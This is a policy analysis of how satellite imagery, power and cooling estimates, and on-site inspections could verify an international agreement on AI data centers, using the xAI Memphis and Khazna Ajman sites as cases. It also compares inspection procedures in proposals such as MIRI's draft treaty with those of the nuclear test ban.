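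| Cooling equipment | How much heat the site can remove | Late, usually in the last months before operation | Anyone who can pay for sharp images | Ordinary data centers, bitcoin mines, factories |
| Substations and power lines | The most power the site can take from the grid | Weeks to months before the power flows | The same buyers | Any large user of electricity, including a neighbor |
| On-site generation | The power the site can make for itself | Shortly before operation | The same buyers, plus readers of public permits | Power plants, factories, backup for other buildings |
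| Heat | Which equipment is running | Only once it runs | People with a drone or aircraft nearby, and customers of a few satellites | Refineries, power plants, bitcoin mines |
| Grid records | Power requested and power delivered | Requests can come well before operation | The utility and its government, unless they publish | Any large user of electricity |

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image of one site can cost several thousand. Any government can afford that for a few dozen sites. Analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or less to recognize most equipment, and less than 30 centimeters to count the small fans on a chiller.

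**Cooling.** Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. The method fails badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

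Epoch believes that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimates of cooling capacity could in theory be off by a factor of two. For Colossus, the Federation reports a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts from Epoch's calculations and calls it consistent with the expected 300, though a range that wide would also be consistent with many other figures.

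Cooling also shows what a site can run, which may differ from what it contains. In September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Memphis from 340 megawatts to 268 while workers were replacing chillers with large cooling towers. There is no public sign that anyone had removed chips. Epoch raised the estimate back to 340 in November without having observed the recovery, because the third substation was due to supply power that fall. Cables connecting the substation to the building were not visible until an image from February 2026.

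Counting the equipment visible in pictures is still a useful check on company claims and outside forecasts. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that when Musk announced a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt, Epoch's researchers could find only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch had also been too optimistic, having expected the site to pass a gigawatt in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* later put the computing equipment there at 490 megawatts in April and 946 in June.

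**Turbines and heat.** xAI could not get enough power from the grid at first, so it brought in gas turbines. An aerial photograph taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 of them. Local officials said that only 15 were running. An ordinary photograph cannot test that, because a turbine looks the same whether it is on or off, so the group flew over with a thermal camera. It reported that nearly all 35 were hot (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025).

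The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, announced in May 2025 that the site had grid power and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until the next substation was ready (*Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, 2025). If 35 had been running, 17 or 18 would remain. On 1 July, thermal images showed 24 still on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The Federation's analyst counted 12 in the October satellite image, fewer than the 15 the county had permitted by then.

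That count covers only one site on one day. xAI had meanwhile placed 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. In Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, a reporter's thermal drone images from January 2026 show 15 of them running, though they had no permits. Someone watching only the first site would have concluded that the turbine problem was over.

Exhaust gases are a much weaker signal. TIME reported that University of Tennessee researchers used public satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis before and after June 2024. The average had risen by 3% and the peaks close to the site by 79%. Traffic and other industry also produce this gas, so a 3% rise would not lead anyone to a data center they didn't already know about. The rise in the peaks is more striking, but the researchers found it by looking near a site they already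 knew about.

Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* explains that the thermal pictures of Memphis and Southaven came from a handheld camera in an airplane and from a drone. Without permission to fly an airplane or drone there, a foreign government would need a thermal satellite, and these have only recently become sharp enough to be useful. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a picture of a site in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. It shows which chillers and transformers were working and which parts of the site were idle.

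But the site in Rockdale is a bitcoin mine. It uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, and it has no AI cluster to declare. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the first pictures from the company's new satellite, which show two refineries and a gas plant. One of the refineries is in Cuba, and the satellite photographed it two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. Thermal images from space can evidently show that a foreign plant is active before its owners announce anything, but an analyst needs other evidence to know what kind of plant it is.

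**Grid records** are the most direct measure of a site's electricity use, and they can give early warning because a large customer has to request power before using it. Memphis is a favorable case because the utility published what xAI was receiving and what it had requested, so the data company Cleanview could compare those figures with a satellite image. Khazna named its supplier in Ajman, the utility EtihadWE, but the study cites no record of what the site has requested or used. Foreign monitors would probably see such records only if an AI agreement required states to provide them.

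### From 100 megawatts to a number of chips

An agreement would probably set its limits in chips or in computing performance, so a monitor would have to convert megawatts into one or the other. Suppose that a site can draw 100 megawatts in total. Some of that goes to cooling, lighting and losses. For large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch assumes that peak power for the whole site is 1.2 times the power for the computing equipment:

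100 MW ÷ 1.2 = 83.3 MW

The next step needs the power per installed chip, which is more than the chip itself uses, because each chip needs a share of a server and a network. According to Epoch AI, a stock market filing by the owner of Colossus 2 gives 220 megawatts for 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 2.0 kilowatts each. Epoch takes this to cover only the servers and adds 14% for the other computing equipment, which makes 2.28 kilowatts:

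83,300 kW ÷ 2.28 kW = about 36,500 chips

The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. The table repeats the calculation for older and newer chips, and for an overhead of 1.4, which Epoch assumes for companies outside the largest cloud providers. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives a range of 190 to 230 kilowatts for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and the table adds the same 14% to that range.

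| Chip | Power per installed chip | Chips at an overhead of 1.2 | Chips at an overhead of 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200, as in Memphis in early 2025 | 1.39 kW | 60,000 | 51,000 |
| GB200 | 2.18 kW | 38,000 | 33,000 |
| GB300 | 2.28 kW | 37,000 | 31,000 |
| Rubin, low estimate | 3.01 kW | 28,000 | 24,000 |
| Rubin, high estimate | 3.64 kW | 23,000 | 20,000 |

So even if a monitor knew that the site could draw 100 megawatts, the site could hold anywhere from 20,000 to 60,000 chips. If the monitor had instead inferred the 83 megawatts of IT power from cooling equipment, the factor of 1.4 would turn that figure into a range of 60 to 117 megawatts. With an unknown chip, the range would be about 16,000 to 84,000 chips. The ends of that range are unlikely, since reaching them would require several errors in the same direction. A monitor who knew the site had GB300 chips could narrow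 the range to between 26,000 and 51,000.

Counting chips can also mislead, because newer chips are more powerful. By Epoch's figures, a GB300 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the 37,000 GB300s would be equivalent to about 92,000 H100s. An agreement that counted chips would treat a cluster of 60,000 H100s as the larger of the two, even though it would have less computing power.

Khazna describes Ajman as 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, which suggests that the 100 megawatts covers only the computing equipment, not the whole site. If so, dividing that figure by 1.2 is a mistake, and the site could hold about 44,000 GB300 chips instead of 37,000.

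In May 2025 the utility was supplying the Memphis site with 150 megawatts. With an overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4, that is enough for about 77,000 to 90,000 of the chips xAI was using then. Epoch, relying partly on Musk's statements, estimated 200,000. The grid-based figure was too low because the grid record left out the turbines that also powered the site. A monitor who relied on that record alone would have missed more than half of the cluster.

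A building's floor area would be an even worse guide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips takes up about half a square meter and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The 36,500 chips in the example would fill 507 racks and take up about 250 square meters, while Khazna's site covers 100,000 square meters. The Federation suggests that pictures of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, might show how many rows of racks the builders plan, though it does not try this at Ajman.

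### Who is using the chips, and for what

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using the site by 1 June. Epoch's next picture, from 15 June, shows no major change since February except some solar panels. The chips still belonged to the same owner, now called SpaceXAI, but a different company was running different models on them, and nothing outside the building revealed the change. Epoch says it often doesn't know who uses an AI data center, or how much of it they use, because the contracts are secret.

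This would be a serious gap in an agreement that puts obligations on the companies that develop AI. It would matter less in one that only required each state to report every large cluster on its territory, because the United States would have to report Colossus 1 whoever was renting it.

Pictures also don't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving an existing one to customers. Power use may give a hint. Hugging Face's *Power, Heat, and Intelligence* puts typical use at around 80% of capacity for training and 40 to 60% for serving. To apply this, a monitor would need the site's capacity and frequent readings of its power use, but the error in estimates of capacity is larger than the difference between the two activities. A site that seemed to be running at 60% might be serving customers, training at 80% of a capacity that the monitor had overestimated, or doing both at once.

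It can be hard to say which rules apply to the turbines, even though everyone can see them. The Federation's study calls the 35 turbines a clear violation because xAI had been offered permits for 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that xAI had no permits at all at the time. County officials said xAI didn't need any, then permitted 15 turbines in July 2025. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency repeated that such turbines require permits, but Mississippi's regulators told Floodlight that the ones in Southaven were exempt because they stood on trailers.

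Counting the turbines again could not settle this dispute. Similarly, a monitor under an AI agreement might establish that a cluster exists and roughly how large it is, but still have to find out whether the state had reported it, whether it was above the threshold and whether an exemption covered it. How often an unexplained site would turn out to be a violation depends on how many innocent sites look the same.

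### Watching a known site and finding an unknown one

Both sites in the Federation's study were publicly known before the analyst started. Khazna had announced Ajman, and xAI's building in Memphis was famous. The study therefore tests how well someone can monitor a site whose location and purpose are already known. It doesn't show how likely an analyst is to find such a site without a lead. The author warns that finding sites that way may not be feasible even for the largest data centers, because their buildings can be too generic.

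The early signs look more impressive in hindsight than they would have at the time. An analyst who knows where a data center stands can go back through old satellite images and find the first fence or new road. In April 2024, nobody had a reason to pick out a short new road beside an old factory in Memphis from the huge number of small changes around the world.

Epoch's methods are closer to a real search, but they too usually begin with a tip. Its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the county, found a large cleared area, and matched the buildings there to those of an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. Satellite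 images can therefore reveal a data center that the searcher didn't know about, at least once the search has been narrowed to a county or an industrial park.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. The rest may not be hard to find, since Epoch has a limited staff, concentrates on the United States and the largest sites, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. A government agency with more money and its own satellites would surely do better. But the missing sites include many below 100 megawatts, which are the least likely to appear in news reports and the least suited to the Federation's method.

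This problem is smaller for the test-ban network, because the signal from a large enough explosion shows analysts where to look. A data center produces no comparable signal at a distance, so a monitor has to choose where to point the camera. Software that searched every image for data centers would help, but the Federation's analyst considers it still mostly conceptual, because it would need a great many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from similar-looking industrial buildings.

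## A worked inspection request for a suspected AI cluster

Suppose that an AI agreement is in force and obliges each member state to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. One member's satellites find a new, undeclared site in another member's territory. The site can draw 150 megawatts, as much as xAI's Memphis site was getting from the grid in May 2025. The dates and numbers in this case are invented, but the items that the test-ban treaty requires in an inspection request show roughly what the accusing state would have to submit.

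The threshold is at least realistic. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100-class chips, which draw around 10 megawatts, as long as nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis.

If the 150-megawatt site held AI chips, it would be far above the threshold. It could hold roughly 30,000 to 90,000 chips at the ratios used earlier for a 100-megawatt site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. That would imply even more chips, but the figure comes from a server's data sheet and probably leaves out cooling.

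### Filling in the request

| Test-ban item | Entry for the hypothetical site | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location and depth, with a margin of error | One building and its power yard, located to within 10 meters; no sign of underground floors | Yes, and more precisely |
| Boundaries of the inspection area | The fenced site and the substation beside it, 0.4 square kilometers | Yes, but much smaller |
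| State to be inspected | The state where the building stands | Yes |
| Probable environment | Above ground, in an industrial park | Partly, as a description of the site |
| Time of the event, with a margin of error | None; land clearing began in May 2028 and cooling equipment appeared in September 2029 | No |
| All data behind the request | Satellite images, estimates of power and cooling, and the list of declared clusters | Yes |
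| Observer | One, from a third state | Yes, but more sensitive |
| Results of consultation | The accused state replied in March 2030 that this is an ordinary cloud data center | Yes, and it matters more |

The missing time makes the evidence harder to cross-check. Under the test ban, Council members can check whether a seismic signal, a trace of xenon and activity at a test site all fit the same moment. For a data center, they would have only a construction history, and construction is legal. The violation would begin indoors, when the operator installed the 10,001st chip without a declaration.

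The accuser of an undeclared AI cluster would also have to estimate the number of chips, with a margin of error, and give reasons for thinking that they are AI chips at all. A test-ban request needs no estimate of yield, because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size. At this site, even the lowest estimate of the number of chips is about three times the threshold. The difficulty is that the accused state has offered an innocent explanation, and nothing in the pictures disproves it.

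### How often a flagged site would be innocent

Suppose that monitors are watching 2,000 large power users and that one of them is an undeclared cluster. Their test flags 90% of undeclared clusters and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. These numbers are purely illustrative. On average the test would flag 0.9 real clusters and about 40 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is a violation would be:

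0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 40) = 2.2%

Even if a test clears 98% of innocent sites, they will cause nearly all the alarms because they so far outnumber the guilty ones.

Now add a second signal that is 20 times likelier at an undeclared cluster than at an innocent site. If the two signals are independent, the second multiplies the odds by 20, from 0.9 against 40 to 18 against 40:

18 ÷ (18 + 40) = 31%

At that point, about two out of three inspections would still find an innocent site. A third independent signal of the same strength would raise the chance to 90%. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

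| Assumption | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of a violation after one signal | After two signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The numbers above | 40 | 2.2% | 31% |
| The first test wrongly flags only 0.5% | 10 | 8.3% | 64% |
| Ten of the 2,000 are undeclared clusters | 40 | 18% | 82% |
| The second signal is only 3 times likelier at a real cluster | 40 | 2.2% | 6.3% |

Nobody knows how many undeclared clusters there would be, but chip production sets a rough limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill 20 sites of 50,000 chips each. The true number of sites is probably much lower, because many of these chips must belong to small owners.

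The last row of the table matters because signals are often less independent than they look. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which makes sense for a cluster disguised as a warehouse, since it would still draw a suspicious amount of power. But a bitcoin mine has a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, so it would trigger both signals for the same innocent reason. Customs records might make a better second signal, because bitcoin mines use different chips from AI clusters. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for imports of high-end chips that far exceed what a region's declared sites need.

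### What else uses that much power

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the most troublesome source of false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The mines average 75 megawatts, and individual mines reach 500, so a 150-megawatt mine would not be unusual.

Ordinary cloud data centers are even harder to tell apart from AI clusters, because they have the same kinds of cooling, generators and substations. The same paper cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Some would be declared AI clusters, which monitors could ignore.

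Aluminum smelters use power on a similar scale. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a small smelter that produces 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 160 megawatts day and night. Chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Satellite images would rule out most of these sites, since a smelter looks little like a data center, but someone with only power records could easily mistake one of them for an AI cluster.

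States could prevent many of these false alarms by listing their large bitcoin mines, cloud data centers and factories in advance. The test-ban treaty similarly provides for states to give voluntary notice of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2023). If the lists accounted for 30 of the 40 innocent sites, the chance that a flagged site was a violation would rise from 2.2% to 8.3% with the same sensors. But a government could list a secret cluster as a bitcoin mine, so monitors would have to visit some of the listed sites.

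Researchers can also measure a false-alarm rate instead of assuming one. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) examines air pollution around the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that supply xAI's second Memphis site. The researchers ran the same analysis on 15 comparison cities and found a statistically clear change in only one, where pollution had fallen. There were therefore no false alarms, but 15 cities are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. A method that gave false alarms in 18% of cities would still have a 5% chance of giving none in 15. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 cities with no false alarms.

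The pollution method would probably miss the hypothetical site anyway. In Southaven, estimated emissions were near or below the detection limit for the first eight months, when the turbines had a capacity of up to 700 megawatts.

### A cluster compared with an explosion

| | Nuclear explosion | AI cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal status | Illegal everywhere | Legal if declared |
| Duration of the violation | An instant | Until the state declares or closes the cluster |
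| Evidence that disappears | Xenon within weeks, argon within months | Computing records, which an operator can delete in hours |
| Evidence that lasts | Damaged rock and long-lived debris | The building and its power supply, and the chips unless someone moves them |
| Possible correction | None | A late declaration |
| Where to look | Somewhere in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers | At a known address |

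An AI agreement could replace the test ban's 96-hour deadline with one of several weeks without losing the main evidence, because inspectors would not need to detect a decaying gas. If the site held 50,000 recent Nvidia chips, they would fill about 700 racks. An operator removing 20 racks a day would need five weeks to empty the building, and satellites might well photograph the trucks.

A faster vote would not save the computing records either, since an operator could delete them long before any team arrived. A more useful rule would require the accused state to preserve all records from the moment it receives a question, and would treat missing records as a violation. In his essay for War on the Rocks, Daley suggests that an agreement could compel data centers to produce usage logs.

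*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a stronger safeguard, in which equipment on a data center's outside connection would make timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic. The operator could later be asked to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints, which would make false logs much harder to pass off as real. But someone has to install this equipment beforehand, so an undeclared cluster would not have it.

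The procedure should still be quick. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. If the procedure took half a year, an operator might finish training a model before the inspectors arrived. The deadline should therefore depend on how quickly a cluster can produce something dangerous. About a month from the first question to the inspectors' arrival seems reasonable.

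That would leave time to ask the accused state for an explanation first, and an AI agreement should require this step. The delay that worried some test-ban negotiators would do much less harm here, and most owners of flagged sites could easily prove their innocence, for example by letting someone see their bitcoin-mining machines. If questioning cleared nine out of ten innocent sites and no guilty ones, the chance that a remaining site was a violation would rise from 2.2% to 18%.

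A state could also correct an honest mistake by declaring the site, much as some governments corrected their chemical weapons declarations after private talks with Britain. But governments might hide clusters until someone asked and then call the omission an oversight, so a late declaration should lead to an inspection too.

The inspected area can be much smaller than under the test ban. Inspectors may need 1,000 square kilometers when they have only an approximate location for an explosion, but that is 10,000 times the size of Khazna's site in Ajman. The fence around the suspected building is a more sensible boundary, although it may sometimes be too narrow, because an operator could put 6,000 chips in each of two nearby buildings and claim that neither was above the threshold. *Epoch AI's Data Centers* treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are close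 together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart.

A circle with a 10-kilometer radius around the first building would solve this, but it would cover 314 square kilometers and probably many unrelated businesses. It would be better to let the accuser name several buildings and give a reason for each. Even this might not be enough in the long run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, a rule based on the size of each site would miss a network of small ones.

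### What inspectors could establish

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how US inspectors could check exported chips. The company would send shipping records, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers. The inspectors would then compare a random sample of the chips with these documents.

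At an undeclared site, inspectors would have no reliable inventory, but they would only have to show that it held more than 10,000 AI chips. Suppose the building has 700 racks and the operator says they all hold ordinary servers. With 72 chips to a rack, a cluster just above the threshold would fill 139 racks, or about a fifth of them. If inspectors opened 20 racks at random, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one with AI chips. They could then count the rest. This method works only if the inspectors choose the racks and the operator has not closed off part of the building.

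Inspectors should not rely on appearances. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men over an alleged scheme to send AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Avellar and Grunewald explain that the men allegedly set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

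The operator of an undeclared cluster would instead want to pass off AI servers as something else. Inspectors could open the machines, switch them on and verify the chips' identities using the cryptographic keys that manufacturers build into them. They could also check power use. If the chips they had found needed 30 megawatts but the site was drawing 120, there would probably be equipment they had not seen. They would have to measure power from any on-site generators as well as from the grid, since turbines once supplied much of the power at the Memphis site.

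Inspectors could also use deeds, invoices and company records to find out who owned the building and the chips. Owners may use shell companies to hide their identity, and a customer in another country may be renting the chips, but the state would still have a duty to declare the cluster.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes clamping a meter onto the site's power cable. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, which uses less power. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

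The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the pattern. The best was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, though, the detection method caught at least 87% of these runs. Varying the work also meant that small-scale training needed 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

These are good results, but all the power data came from a model rather than a real data center, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. An operator could also pause training while the inspectors were there. The meter would therefore be much more useful installed permanently at a declared site than used during a short visit to an undeclared one.

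| Question | Evidence inspectors would need | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many AI chips are there, and of what type? | A count, a random sample and the chips' built-in keys | The operator may have moved some |
| How much power can the site use? | Meters, equipment ratings and bills | Easy to miss power generated on site |
| Who owns the site and the chips? | Deeds, invoices and company records | Shell companies |
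| Are the chips training a model now? | A power meter, for at least a day | The operator can pause |
| What have they computed in the past? | Activity logs and training records | The operator can delete or falsify them |
| What can the resulting model do? | Access to the model for testing | The most sensitive access, and copies may be elsewhere |

The first row would be enough to settle the hypothetical case, because the agreement only requires states to declare clusters above a certain size. If the agreement limited how much computing a developer could use to train a model, inspectors would also need the records. If it required safety tests, they would also need access to the model, or at least to trustworthy test results.

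### Trade secrets and security

Companies and governments would have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A data center may hold models worth billions of dollars, its customers' private data, or military and intelligence work. Even the layout could help an attacker. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. An article in Lawfare recommends stricter rules on who may enter sensitive data centers and what hardware they may bring in. Such rules would cover foreign inspectors carrying meters and cameras.

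Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. False alarms strengthen the objection. If only 31% of inspected sites had violations, most inspections would expose the secrets of someone who had done nothing wrong.

Managed access, as under the test ban, could answer much of this, because inspectors can count chips without learning what is on them:

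- Staff could turn off screens and cover network equipment and customers' names.
- Inspectors could choose the racks, while the operator's staff opened them.
- The inspected state could supply the photographer and review the pictures, as the test-ban treaty allows.
- Inspectors could be barred from connecting anything to the computers, except for an agreed procedure to check the chips' keys.

A power meter also needs a limit on what it reports. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm of training depends partly on the model's size and on how the operator divides the work among the chips, so the raw readings might reveal something about both. The meter could be set to report only whether it had detected training, much like the test ban's restricted radiation detectors.

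But an AI agreement could not copy the test ban's access rules unchanged. Keeping inspectors out of buildings until the continuation period would make no sense, because nearly all the evidence is indoors. A single restricted-access site can also be 40 times the size of the Ajman site, so a state could put the whole data center off limits. Inspectors at a suspected test site can still sample gas or listen for aftershocks outside a closed area, but outside a closed data center they could measure little more than power and heat. The agreement would need a minimum set of checks that no state could refuse, such as a count of the racks, a random sample and a power reading.

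Inspections of declared clusters could be less intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that more sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Automated checks would not help at first with an undeclared cluster, because nobody would have installed the equipment.

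Managed access, such as covering screens, also works less well when inspectors need records or models, because they cannot check a training log they are not allowed to read. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have examined and trust, where software would check the secret material and release only the result. They think states could verify rules on data center computing this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also see promise in confidential checks, but warn that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. For now, an inspection could probably show that a state should have declared a cluster, but could not reliably show what the cluster had been used for.

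## Who would order an AI inspection

Even if inspectors could prove that a state had failed to declare an AI cluster, someone would first have to order the inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, a member state has to make an accusation and 30 governments have to support it. Proposals for AI agreements differ widely on who would take these steps, and some leave the question open.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues outlined a system that would use satellites and power data to find suspicious sites. Inspectors would visit data centers periodically, stay there permanently or arrive at short notice in response to suspicions. They cited chemical weapons inspections and the test ban as precedents, but left for later work the questions of who would order an inspection and what should follow a violation. They also noted that on-site methods may require the suspected state's permission.

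The most detailed of the later proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article for Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a monitoring network whose alarms could start an inspection without an accuser. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks and treat inspections of suspected sites as a supplement. To study how verification would work, Daley imagines a limited agreement between the United States and China.

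| | What evidence counts | Who may ask | Who decides | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-ban treaty | Shared sensors and states' own technical data | A member state | 30 of 51 Council members | A report to all members, then possible penalties |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Any credible information, including from whistleblowers | A member state, or the Council itself | The United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |
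| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Anomalies in power, chip export and cloud data | Nobody has to, though states may | A preset trigger | Left open |
| Baker and colleagues | Satellite images and open sources, backed by evidence from chips and staff | Left open | Left open | Refusal could itself count as a sign of cheating |
| Daley | Records of chip use, compared with chip inventories | A jointly run secretariat | Left open | Penalties that both states have agreed in advance |

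Harack and colleagues put less weight on outside evidence because satellites and intelligence can show roughly what a state is building, such as its chips and power supply, but cannot reliably show what it is computing. They would rely mainly on checks that states accept inside their own data centers.

### A veto for the accused

The MIRI draft would ban large training runs and require each state to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The treaty's Executive Council could also propose one based on its technical staff's analysis, so a small state would not have to accuse a powerful one in public.

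Once the Council approved an inspection, the host state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from a member state could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. This would be a good way to stop an operator from trucking the chips away, but it would not stop anyone inside from deleting records.

The approval step is the weak point, because the Council would decide by consensus and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The draft's articles on the Council and on inspections do not take away a member's vote when the suspected site is its own. Each country could therefore veto any inspection on its own territory. To block an inspection under the test ban, either country would need 21 other members of that treaty's Executive Council to withhold their votes.

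The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, although the draft tries to limit delays by having the staff keep lists of acceptable people in advance.

In practice, challenge inspections under this draft would mostly be something the two leading AI powers could impose on everyone else. Between themselves, they would have to rely on their intelligence agencies, continuous monitoring of declared data centers and the threat of retaliation. If a state had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could respond by itself. It would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but could resort to cyberattacks or military strikes if all else failed. The Council would review such actions afterward. Since it decides by consensus, a Council member that had launched a strike could presumably block a finding against itself.

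MIRI's *Summary* (2026) defends the arrangement as a way to prevent war, because governments that feared superintelligence might attack if they had no better option. This is a fair argument for having an inspection procedure, but the veto removes inspection as an option in the case where a war would be most dangerous.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, far more than the three or seven a year that the Soviet Union and the United States argued over in 1963. Even 20 might not be enough, because the limit on chips is so low. By Epoch AI's figures, a cluster at the limit of 16 H100s needs about 25 kilowatts, including cooling, which is roughly as much as 25 American homes use. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 10,000 chips should be fairly easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 quite difficult, while detection at 1,000 is uncertain.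 Satellites and power data could therefore provide reliable grounds for an inspection only when a cluster was about 600 times the permitted size.

For smaller clusters, the draft relies largely on people, and it would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. An inspection could be based on one employee's account, which would not be enough for a request under the test ban. The draft also forbids states from deliberately hiding things from each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. A government that disguised a data center as a warehouse would be breaking the agreement even if the chips were doing something harmless.

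### Inspections without an accuser

The Uppsala proposal is meant to avoid the need for an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They concluded that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectors and a permanent monitoring network. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would respond to an anomaly or a state's request, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

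They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron, so they want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically. The chemical weapons record fits this explanation but cannot prove it, since states without a patron have not faced challenge inspections either. But an automatic trigger would remove the need for any government to speak up, whether governments keep quiet because they fear a great power, retaliation or embarrassment.

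An automatic trigger would also treat states more equally, at least in principle. The same reading would lead to the same inspection in Ohio, Ajman or Inner Mongolia. If the Council had to vote on each inspection, a state with many allies on it would be much less likely to be inspected.

The main difficulty is that most data on electricity and cloud services come from inside the suspected state, which could falsify or withhold them, especially those from a secret cluster. Seismic waves, by contrast, cross borders, so a state that tests a bomb cannot keep them from its neighbors' instruments. Chip export data are harder to falsify or withhold because the seller's government also has a record, but they would miss smuggled chips and those made domestically.

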